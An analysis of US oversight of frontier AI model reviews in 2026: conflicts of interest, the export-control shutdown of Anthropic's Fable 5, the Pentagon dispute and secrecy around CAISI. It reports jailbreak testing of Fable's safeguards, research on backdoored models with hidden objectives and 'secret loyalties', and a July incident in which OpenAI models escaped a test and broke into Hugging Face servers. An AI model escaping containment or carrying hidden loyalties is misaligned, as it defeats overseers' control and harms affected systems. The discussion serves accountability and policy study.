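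The disclosures therefore show that Sacks had ties to the industry, but not how much he could gain from a shorter review. The companies most directly affected were frontier developers, and he had reportedly sold his stakes in at least two of them. Companies that build products on frontier models might benefit from getting new models sooner, but that gain is indirect and hard to measure. Sacks also strongly believes that regulation will slow the United States in its race with China, so he might have given Trump the same advice even if he had never invested in the industry.

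The result is also hard to call capture by the whole industry, because the companies disagreed. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the order that Sacks helped to stop. The calls from Musk and Zuckerberg are evidence that some developers tried to influence the decision, but not that they changed Trump's mind.

A ban on advisers with such investments would have deprived the government of Sacks's knowledge of the technology business, but not of any skill in testing models. He could have stepped aside from decisions about the review period and left them to the officials who had spent weeks negotiating the draft. But by May he had left his official post. It is unclear which ethics rules still applied to him, and a recusal rule for officials would not stop a private investor from calling the president.

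## Political direction and pressure on companies

Political leaders can bias a review in favour of a company they like or against one they are fighting. In May a private investor's phone call helped derail the first draft of the order on reviews. In June a warning from Amazon's chief executive led the White House to force two Anthropic models off the market, although the government had already helped test one of them.

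### How the government shut down Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was a version of a more tightly controlled model, Mythos 5, and had safeguards to stop people using it for hacking. According to a source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets round a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

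On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, contacted senior officials. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's researchers had got the model to give information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that placed both models under export controls. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching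 the models off for everyone, and users lost access at about 10 p.m. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of American companies and agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide on 1 July, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

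### Was it about security?

David Sacks, by then a member of the president's science council, gave the administration's account on X the day after the shutdown. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way round Fable's safeguards, that officials had asked Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. An official told Axios that other models on the market were less of a threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. There may have been another reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a source who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with it.

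Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this, no frontier developer could release anything. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to set out a fair and transparent process for using it.

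Both sides agree that somebody found a bypass and that Anthropic declined to withdraw the model over it. The source at Anthropic complained that officials gave no details of the threat, but the company's statement acknowledges that officials described the suspected bypass orally. The two sides disagree mainly about how serious the bypass was.

The security concern was probably genuine, since several companies raised it. But export controls were an odd remedy. They can keep a model from foreigners but not from American criminals, so they dealt with the reported weakness only because Anthropic had to shut the models down completely.

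Sacks denied any link with Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Two weeks after its order to Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration, so the request suggests that hostility was not the whole explanation. Anthropic got an order and OpenAI only a request, but this could be because Fable was already public and GPT-5.6 had not yet launched.

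Whatever the motive, politicians made the decision. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Amazon had taken its concerns to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, was holding technical meetings in Washington the following week while Lutnick discussed access to the models at the G7 summit. Nothing public indicates that CAISI or the NSA had made an adverse finding about Fable before the order. If government testers did consider the safeguards adequate, their work had very little influence once companies started calling the White House.

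### Amazon's three positions

Amazon had several interests in the outcome, and they did not all point the same way:

- It is a major investor in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if the warning hurt the company.
- It sells cloud computing to businesses and governments, whose systems hackers could attack with the model's help.
- It is a government contractor, and in May it had joined the group of companies with agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. This gave it a reason to be helpful to officials.

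Amazon's investment makes its warning more believable, because people rarely exaggerate a danger at their own expense. The contracts weaken the warning only slightly, because Amazon had no known obligation to the government to give it.

It is also unclear who started the tests. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, and Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. If officials did ask, Amazon was in effect an outside evaluator of a company it partly owned. GAO's standards would treat that stake as a threat to an auditor's independence, whichever way it might bias the result.

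Amazon's motives would matter less if outsiders could judge its evidence. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. She said the researchers had found the kind of flaws that defenders need AI to find. Her opinion is useful because she read the report, but Anthropic chose her to read it.

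### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

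At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

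Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including non-military work.

The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, gave its written reasons in a four-page memo of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the company had sought an approval role in operations, and that it had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. Michael later said the claim about an approval role referred to a meeting at which Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call it for permission to make an exception to the company's limits. Anthropic responded with evidence that it cannot see, alter or switch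 off a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

A narrower argument for the Pentagon, which does not depend on sabotage, is that commanders face uncertainty whenever an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors from using Claude in their other work.

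The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged its use of them in two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She pointed out that the government now accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. She also cited an email in which Michael told Amodei "I think we are very close here" about their contract talks. He sent it on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation.

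On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon thought its contract allowed. The majority also found no breach of the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts' rulings therefore differ on constitutional as well as statutory grounds.

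The government was expected to appeal against the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case the company had lost, and the request was still pending in late November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, complains that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress's own words describe different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

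Both lawsuits concern what the Pentagon may buy, and neither shows that anyone altered an evaluation. They matter for reviews because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, whose head has publicly accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". If the NSA's director warned the public about an Anthropic model, outsiders would have to wonder whether the model was dangerous or the department was retaliating against the company. That doubt would make even an honest warning much weaker evidence.

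A clear verdict on a rival's model would also be less convincing. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a widespread suspicion that senior officials pick favourites for personal and political reasons.

However, senior officials' hostility did not determine every decision made below them. The NSA was using Mythos by April, while its parent department was telling the courts that Anthropic could not be trusted. Technical staff evidently had some freedom to judge a model on its merits, at least when they wanted to use it.

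### CAISI's informal line to the White House

CAISI is a civilian body in a different department, but it is also exposed to political influence. In November an Associated Press report on ABC News cited two former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

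Critics fear that the White House could have the centre's findings altered or toned down to please the technology industry. Anthropic met the opposite problem in June, but the same arrangement allows both. An informal arrangement also makes interference harder to trace, because an official could ask for a softer conclusion in conversation, and there might be no written instruction for Congress to request later. Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre no longer published its reports.

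Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It would benefit from both, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give it more funding and support. Prominence might help more than money, since Congress decides the budget and the White House can only request money. In June, officials with direct access to the president decided what happened to Fable, so a centre that reported to the White House might at least have had its test results considered.

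The change may also be smaller than it looks. CAISI already answered to Lutnick, a political appointee who signed the order against Anthropic. The White House had also removed CAISI's director in April without needing a new reporting line. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed one of CAISI's findings, but the centre has stopped publishing, so outsiders would probably not know.

### Would the government look for loyalty to itself?

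Politicians might also influence the models themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, worries about "secret loyalties", where training makes a model covertly advance somebody's interests whenever it can. A model with a secret loyalty to an official might, for example, overlook intelligence that incriminated that official. The argument in FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* has four premises:

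- Hidden objectives are possible, and testers who can only put questions to a model will probably miss them.
- The executive branch has enough power over developers to get its preferences built into their models.
- Only agencies within the executive branch are in a position to check.
- Those agencies have reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but not for loyalty to the executive.

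It concludes that an evaluator answering to Congress should do the checking.

The first premise has experimental support. In 2024 researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour failed and taught the models to hide their reasoning. In another experiment auditors looked for a goal that researchers had planted in a model, and only those with access to its internal parameters and training data found it. These results show that models can have hidden objectives and that auditors with enough access can find them. They do not show how common such objectives are, because the researchers planted them deliberately.

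The events of 2026 partly support the second premise. The government buys the developers' models, licenses chip exports and enforces antitrust law. In June it shut down a leading product within a day. But Anthropic chose to lose the Pentagon's business and go to court rather than give up two contract terms. Building a secret loyalty into a model would be a much bigger concession, and the engineers who built it could expose it.

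FAI replies that officials do not need to ask for anything, because companies that depend on the government learn to anticipate what it wants. This is plausible for a mild political slant, which a company might introduce without quite admitting it, but less so for a secret loyalty that somebody has to design and conceal.

The third premise is wrong as stated. Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations tested Fable before its release, and METR receives early access to other models. But Fable's outside testers were attacking its safeguards, not searching for hidden objectives, and most outside auditors can only ask a model questions. The premise is more accurate for the versions the military uses. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers evaluate each new Claude model before putting it into service, and the public cannot repeat those evaluations.

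The fourth premise treats the executive branch as one person. In June, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, were fighting over who should lead the response to Mythos, so either might have been glad to learn that a model secretly favoured the other. A new administration would also have good reason to examine the models its predecessor left. The premise is stronger when the loyalty is to the sitting president. Staff who found such a loyalty would have to report it to people the president can dismiss, and Collin Burns's removal from CAISI shows how quickly that can happen. Agencies therefore have some incentive to look for this kind of loyalty, but it is weak.

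The foundation joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, so it is not neutral about how the administration treats developers. It also offers no evidence that any model is secretly loyal to an official. Its argument is still a good reason to let someone outside the executive branch examine the models, because the harm could be severe and staff at the agencies best able to find such a loyalty would risk their jobs in doing so.

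### Protection from politicians or from industry

Keeping politicians away from a reviewer that has no legal powers deprives it of the powerful support it needs when a company will not cooperate. On 12 June Anthropic resisted hours of requests from senior officials and complied only after receiving a legal order, which CAISI could not have issued. If CAISI were cut off from the White House but still relied on companies to grant access voluntarily, it would have even more reason to go easy on them.

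Formal independence from the president has not always protected regulators from industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board was an independent commission, yet Carpenter and Moss consider it the best candidate for an example of regulatory capture.

A reviewer backed by the White House can stand up to a company, but the White House can then choose which companies it confronts. This is tolerable if the reviewer reaches its technical findings before politicians decide how to respond. In June that order seems to have been reversed, with the decision made on a Friday and CAISI's technical meetings held the following week.

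When political leaders want what companies want, as the shortening of the review period suggests they sometimes do, a reviewer that answers to those leaders may face pressure from both. CAISI is in roughly this position now, because developers can refuse to give it their models and the White House can dismiss its director. To be less exposed to both, it would need a legal right to test models and a secure budget, which only Congress can provide.

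## What secrecy does to outside confidence

If outsiders could compare a reviewer's conclusion with the evidence, they could judge whether a company or the White House had softened the conclusion. In reviews of AI models, they can now see almost none of the conclusions or the evidence. There are good security reasons for some of this secrecy, but they do not apply equally to everything the agencies withhold.

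### Five things a reviewer can keep secret

| What is secret | Security case for secrecy | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| The test questions | Hostile states could learn which attacks the government can detect, and developers could train models to look safe on the test | The chance to repeat the tests or judge whether they measure real danger |
| The threshold | A developer could keep a model just below it | The ability to predict which models need review and to check that the NSA treats companies alike |
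| The list of models reviewed | Foreign spies could learn which unreleased models are most worth stealing | Knowing whether anyone has examined a particular model |
| The findings | A detailed account of a flaw helps attackers until someone fixes it | Warnings, and the chance to correct reviewers' mistakes |
| The reasons for a decision | They could reveal intelligence sources | A way to tell a security decision from a political one |

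The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. The Associated Press report on ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. A carmaker that designs for a known crash test at least makes its cars safer in that kind of crash, but a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to fail them and leave the rest of its hacking ability intact.

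Security concerns usually justify withholding only the details of a review's findings and of the government's reasons for acting. Reviewers can announce that a model's safeguards failed without explaining how to defeat them, and the government can say it acted on evidence of misuse without saying how it got the evidence. The list of reviewed models is sensitive mainly before their release, when a rival or spy could learn something from it.

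Keeping the list secret can do as much damage as dishonesty. In the earlier invented example, 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and an honest evaluator flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Suppose that it publishes every warning but reviews only half the models, chosen at random, and does not say which. It clears 20 dangerous models and 360 safe ones, and never sees another 100 dangerous models and 400 safe ones. A hospital that finds no warning about a model cannot tell which group the model belongs to, so it has to combine them:

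P(dangerous | no warning) = (20 + 100) / (380 + 500) = 120 / 880 ≈ 14%

This is the same risk as with an evaluator that reviews everything but suppresses half its adverse findings. If the honest evaluator published its list, the hospital would know the risk was about 5% for a model it had cleared (20 / 380) and 20% for one it had not reviewed (100 / 500). If the evaluator published neither its list nor any warnings, the hospital could learn nothing from the absence of a warning.

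### The halt to CAISI's publications

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models reported security weaknesses, and it released an evaluation of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order on reviews, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. The centre was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

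According to the Journal, the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern could justify withholding details about the most capable American models, but it is a poor reason to stop publishing evaluations like the two on DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download and test. Implementing the order could explain a short pause, but the White House said it had finished the framework by August, and the centre was still not publishing in November.

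Rivalry within the government may also have played a part. The Journal described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the paper only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and testing organisations, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. Budd is a Republican, like the president, and accused nobody of hiding anything, so his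 letter is some evidence that the case for publication does not depend on distrust of this administration.

### Who may read the framework

The administration also decided not to publish the framework for reviewing models. *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues, 2026) points out that Executive Order 14409 makes the benchmarking secret but does not classify the framework. A White House official acknowledged in August that the document was unclassified, but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government was therefore not claiming that the whole document would endanger national security if published. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling".

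According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies will get the details. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Accounts differ on how far smaller companies were involved. Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that several attended the 4 August meeting, along with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. But Gold wrote in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations and that only a few people had seen the text. Both could be right, since a company can attend a briefing without having had a say in the draft.

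On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the consumer organisation Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that he might have to withhold some parts, but argued that sharing it only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could lead to regulatory capture.

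The disadvantage is plausible, because a company that knows the rules can plan its releases around them and tell customers what a review involves, while its rivals have to guess. But the framework reportedly covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities, so many small developers would not need a review for some time. They may lose more if they cannot find out how to become "trusted partners", who get new models early. The Center for American Progress also worries about political favours, and gives the hypothetical example of the White House granting early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported this happening, but outsiders cannot rule it out without a public list of partners.

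None of this shows that large companies asked for secrecy, and Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would require evidence that they did. In June, Anthropic called for a transparent process set out in statute. Two Democratic senators have asked the administration about industry influence on the framework, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

Protect Democracy, whose lawsuit produced 132 largely uninformative pages, asked for the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of the companies taking part and the rules for choosing partners. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. By early November the administration had declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

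Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts this with the response to an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, had published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts of what the models did. The complaint argues that evaluators now working on this problem cannot know whether the government's reviews test for it. The incident shows that companies and evaluators can publish a good deal about AI hacking, though it is harder to be open about a weakness that still exists than about a past attack.

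### De Mooy's five questions

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government has good reason to review frontier models before release and to classify some technical details. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer these questions about the framework:

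1. **What makes a model covered?** The government should publish the kinds of ability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA's director decides. A developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will need review.
2. **How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?** There should be a maximum period, after which the developer can release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.
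3. **Who decides who gets early access, and by what criteria?** About 100 organisations had access when De Mooy wrote in August, but the government had published no criteria for choosing them.
4. **What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?** It should get a written explanation, with cuts only where national security requires them, and be able to appeal to another authority.
5. **What will the public be told, and when?** De Mooy asks for yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews, an unclassified summary for Congress, and prompt notice of any restriction.

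Outsiders can answer only parts of the first two questions. Press reports give a loose definition of a covered model, and the order limits the government's early access to 30 days. De Mooy points out that the release of GPT-5.6 left it unclear when the 30 days start and what would justify an extension. Officials finished the framework after that release, so the final version may have settled both points, but companies outside the process cannot check.

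Her second proposal could let a dangerous model be released because reviewers were slow. But the order already gives nobody the power to stop a release, so the proposal would mainly force officials who want a delay to name the other law they are relying on.

De Mooy's model for the first question is export control. For decades the government has published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip, so that companies can tell whether the rules apply to them, but has kept its assessment methods secret. The order that shut down Fable used export-control law, but the government had published no criteria that would have warned Anthropic or its customers.

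The comparison supports publishing some kind of threshold, but an AI model has no equivalent of key length. A company knows a key's length from its own design, whereas it can learn how good a model is at hacking only by testing it, and the result depends partly on the testers' skill. The nearest substitute is the amount of computing used in training. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ calculations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. De Mooy recognises that this measure is crude, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing and can improve a model after its main training with little extra computing.

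She therefore wants a published threshold to serve only as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous abilities. The NSA could also describe the abilities in words, for example by saying that it will designate a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. That would be less precise than a number but would reveal very little about the tests.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

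The NSA has kept its reasons secret before, and in one case it lost trust for decades as a result, although later findings point away from wrongdoing. In 2000 the US government adopted a digital signature standard that included a set of recommended elliptic curves. The NSA had supplied the numbers, called seeds, used to generate several of these curves, and it did not explain how it had chosen them.

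The most widely used of the curves have equations of this form, where p is a large prime number and "mod p" means that only the remainder after division by p counts:

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

The designers got b by putting the seed through a hash function, which scrambles a number in a way that nobody can practically reverse. The NSA therefore could not have picked a weak curve and worked backwards to its seed, but it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. If it secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it would have needed about a million tries. Anybody could confirm that the seeds produced the curves, but not that the NSA had chosen the seeds innocently.

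Some people suspected a back door in the NIST elliptic curves for more than two decades. An NSA employee recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so searchers looked for the phrase, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the answer. On 16 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its models had taken less than half an hour to trace the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Valsorda reported in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that he had reproduced the result. If the seeds did come from such a generator, a back door is much less plausible, because the NSA would have had far less freedom to search for a weak curve.

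To outsiders, the seeds looked much like the fixed points in Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA's random number method, which probably contained a back door. In both cases the agency supplied unexplained numbers for a public standard and had the skill and a motive to weaken it. Outsiders had good reason to distrust both, even if Anthropic's and Valsorda's findings suggest that they were wrong about the seeds. The NSA could have avoided much of this distrust by explaining in 2000 how it had generated the seeds, which would not have revealed any secrets about how it breaks codes.

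Those findings also contradict the employee's story of a joke phrase, which suggests that secrecy can make it harder for an agency to clear itself later. If the NSA does not record why it designated one AI model and not another, it may be unable to show in ten years that it treated the two companies fairly, even if it did.

### Who can still check classified work

A few bodies can see work that is kept from the public. The intelligence committees of the House and Senate have the broadest access, since the law requires intelligence agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed". But their members cannot normally tell the public what they learn. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew about the secret collection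 of phone records but could not say so, and the public learned of it that June from Edward Snowden's leaks.

The committees also depend on what agencies choose to explain. Senator Mark Warner is vice chair of the Senate committee, yet in August 2026 he and four other Democrats were still asking which officials evaluate models, what standards they use and how a company can challenge a decision. In their letter (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026), the senators also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. Warner may have known more than the letter suggests, because the senators requested an unclassified reply that they could discuss openly.

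Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside their own agencies. The NSA's inspector general can read classified records and report problems to Congress. De Mooy proposes that reviewers be required to notify an inspector general or Congress when they don't publish what they should. However, the defence secretary can stop an investigation by the NSA's inspector general to protect national security, provided he tells the congressional committees. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17, including the Defense Department's. The White House offices that help run the framework have no inspector general.

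The Government Accountability Office answers to Congress, so it is further from the president's control. The order gives the office no role, which Hickok criticises, but it does not need one, because Congress can ask it to audit the reviews and some of its staff have security clearances. The difficulty is getting the records. The office can sue most agencies that withhold them, but not over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. It is unclear whether he could designate tests of a commercial AI model this way.

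Congress has not always used the office even when it could. In 2008 its head, David Walker, told a Senate hearing that the office still had space at the NSA but left it empty because no requests were coming in. If Congress asked for an audit of the AI reviews, the auditors could check fairly easily whether the NSA had followed its procedures. They would need people who know how to test frontier models to judge whether the NSA's tests were any good.

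## Who else could do the evaluating

A GAO audit would leave the NSA in charge of the reviews. Several groups have proposed going further and giving some or all of the evaluating to another body: a stronger civilian centre, government-funded research centres, an evaluator that answers to Congress, or private auditors under government supervision.

### The case for the security agencies

The security agencies are in the best position to write hard tests. The strongest models now score so high on routine hacking tests that the scores hardly distinguish them. A better test would require a model to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that his firm would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and that the Russian and North Korean governments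 bid up the prices. A hundred would cost $5 million to $10 million, while Congress gives CAISI only $10 million a year for all its work. The NSA finds flaws like these itself and keeps some of them secret, so it could probably write the test at little extra cost.

The NSA also employs people who break into foreign networks professionally, and they can probably uncover more of a model's abilities than testers who know hacking only from exercises. They know what hostile states can already do, and they have security clearances, which the staff of a new civilian body might wait months for. The agency doesn't need the free computing that companies give to private testers.

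These are good reasons to use the NSA's knowledge in a review, but weaker reasons to let its director decide which models need one. The agency could write questions and brief the testers while another body ran the tests and reached the verdict. But when the questions use secret flaws, anyone who reads the model's answers also learns about the flaws, so people with clearances would have to do that part of the testing.

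Leaving reviews to the security agencies would not protect the reviews from politics either, because the president can dismiss the NSA's director, as Trump did with General Timothy Haugh in April 2025.

### A civilian centre with its own law and budget

No statute sets out CAISI's duties, so an administration can change or drop them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's funding this year at about $15 million, about a third of it a loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer also reports that CAISI seems to have tested Fable days before the government shut the model down, and that CAISI's director received a briefing on what the model could do, but that the tests seem to have had little influence on the decision.

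The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the centre in law. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 18 June 2026, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), and the House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0. Roll Call (2026) reported that the bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and that the committee put off possible changes to its funding. A House rule limits the funding such bills can authorise to a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which is $20 million for the centre. The bill also orders a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers.

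Even $20 million would fall well short of the cost of testing for the most serious dangers. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a centre able to do this would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. It would need 80 to 150 technical staff and a computing facility that hostile states could not break into. Without that security, the centre could not safely hold a copy of a developer's model, which some tests require. Other tests use secret data, such as nuclear weapon designs. The facility could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips.

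A statute would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it would not necessarily protect the director. The White House removed Collin Burns within days, and it could still remove a successor if the law only established the centre. Congress could also prohibit dismissing the director except for misconduct. The Supreme Court struck down similar protections for the heads of two agencies in 2020 and 2021, though both had far more power than the head of a testing centre would.

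The House bill would mostly let CAISI continue its current work, so developers could still refuse to hand over their models. For now, it would also leave the centre in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth. Transformer's sources said some lawmakers had considered moving it to the departments of Energy, Defense or State. Energy has laboratories with nuclear expertise, but it also inherited the side of the Atomic Energy Commission that promoted nuclear power. A move to Defense would put the civilian centre under the same secretary as the NSA.

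A separate bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would also formally establish CAISI (Office of Sen. Young, 2026). An earlier version got through committee in 2024, but when its supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, a few Republicans objected, including Ted Cruz, who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee (Axios, *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, 2026).

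### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain already has a well-funded civilian evaluator, the AI Security Institute, which is part of the government's science and technology department. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers, so it relies on developers for access. Its initial funding was £100 million. Transformer reports that the institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, which implies a budget of somewhat under $90 million a year.

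The institute's findings are also easier to see. The reports released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some too, because the companies choose what to include. But the British institute also publishes results itself, including unflattering ones, and it gives away its testing software, Inspect, so that others can run similar tests.

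The institute has close links to the security agencies. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director. The institute can therefore draw on secret knowledge of hacking while a civilian department keeps control of the evaluation. These links might also lead its staff to see models as GCHQ does, though GCHQ does not decide which models they test.

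The British government has other dealings with the companies, however. In February 2025 the science and technology department signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic about using its models in public services, and that July it signed one with OpenAI that also covered investment in data centres. The minister responsible for the institute therefore also wants the companies' products and investment. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, which gives the institute's findings a route to him but ties the institute to the government's plans.

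There is no public evidence that these deals have softened a finding. The institute's record suggests that a voluntary evaluator can tell the public a lot if it has enough money and its government lets it publish. CAISI currently has neither, and a new statute would not guarantee them.

### Research centres as assessors

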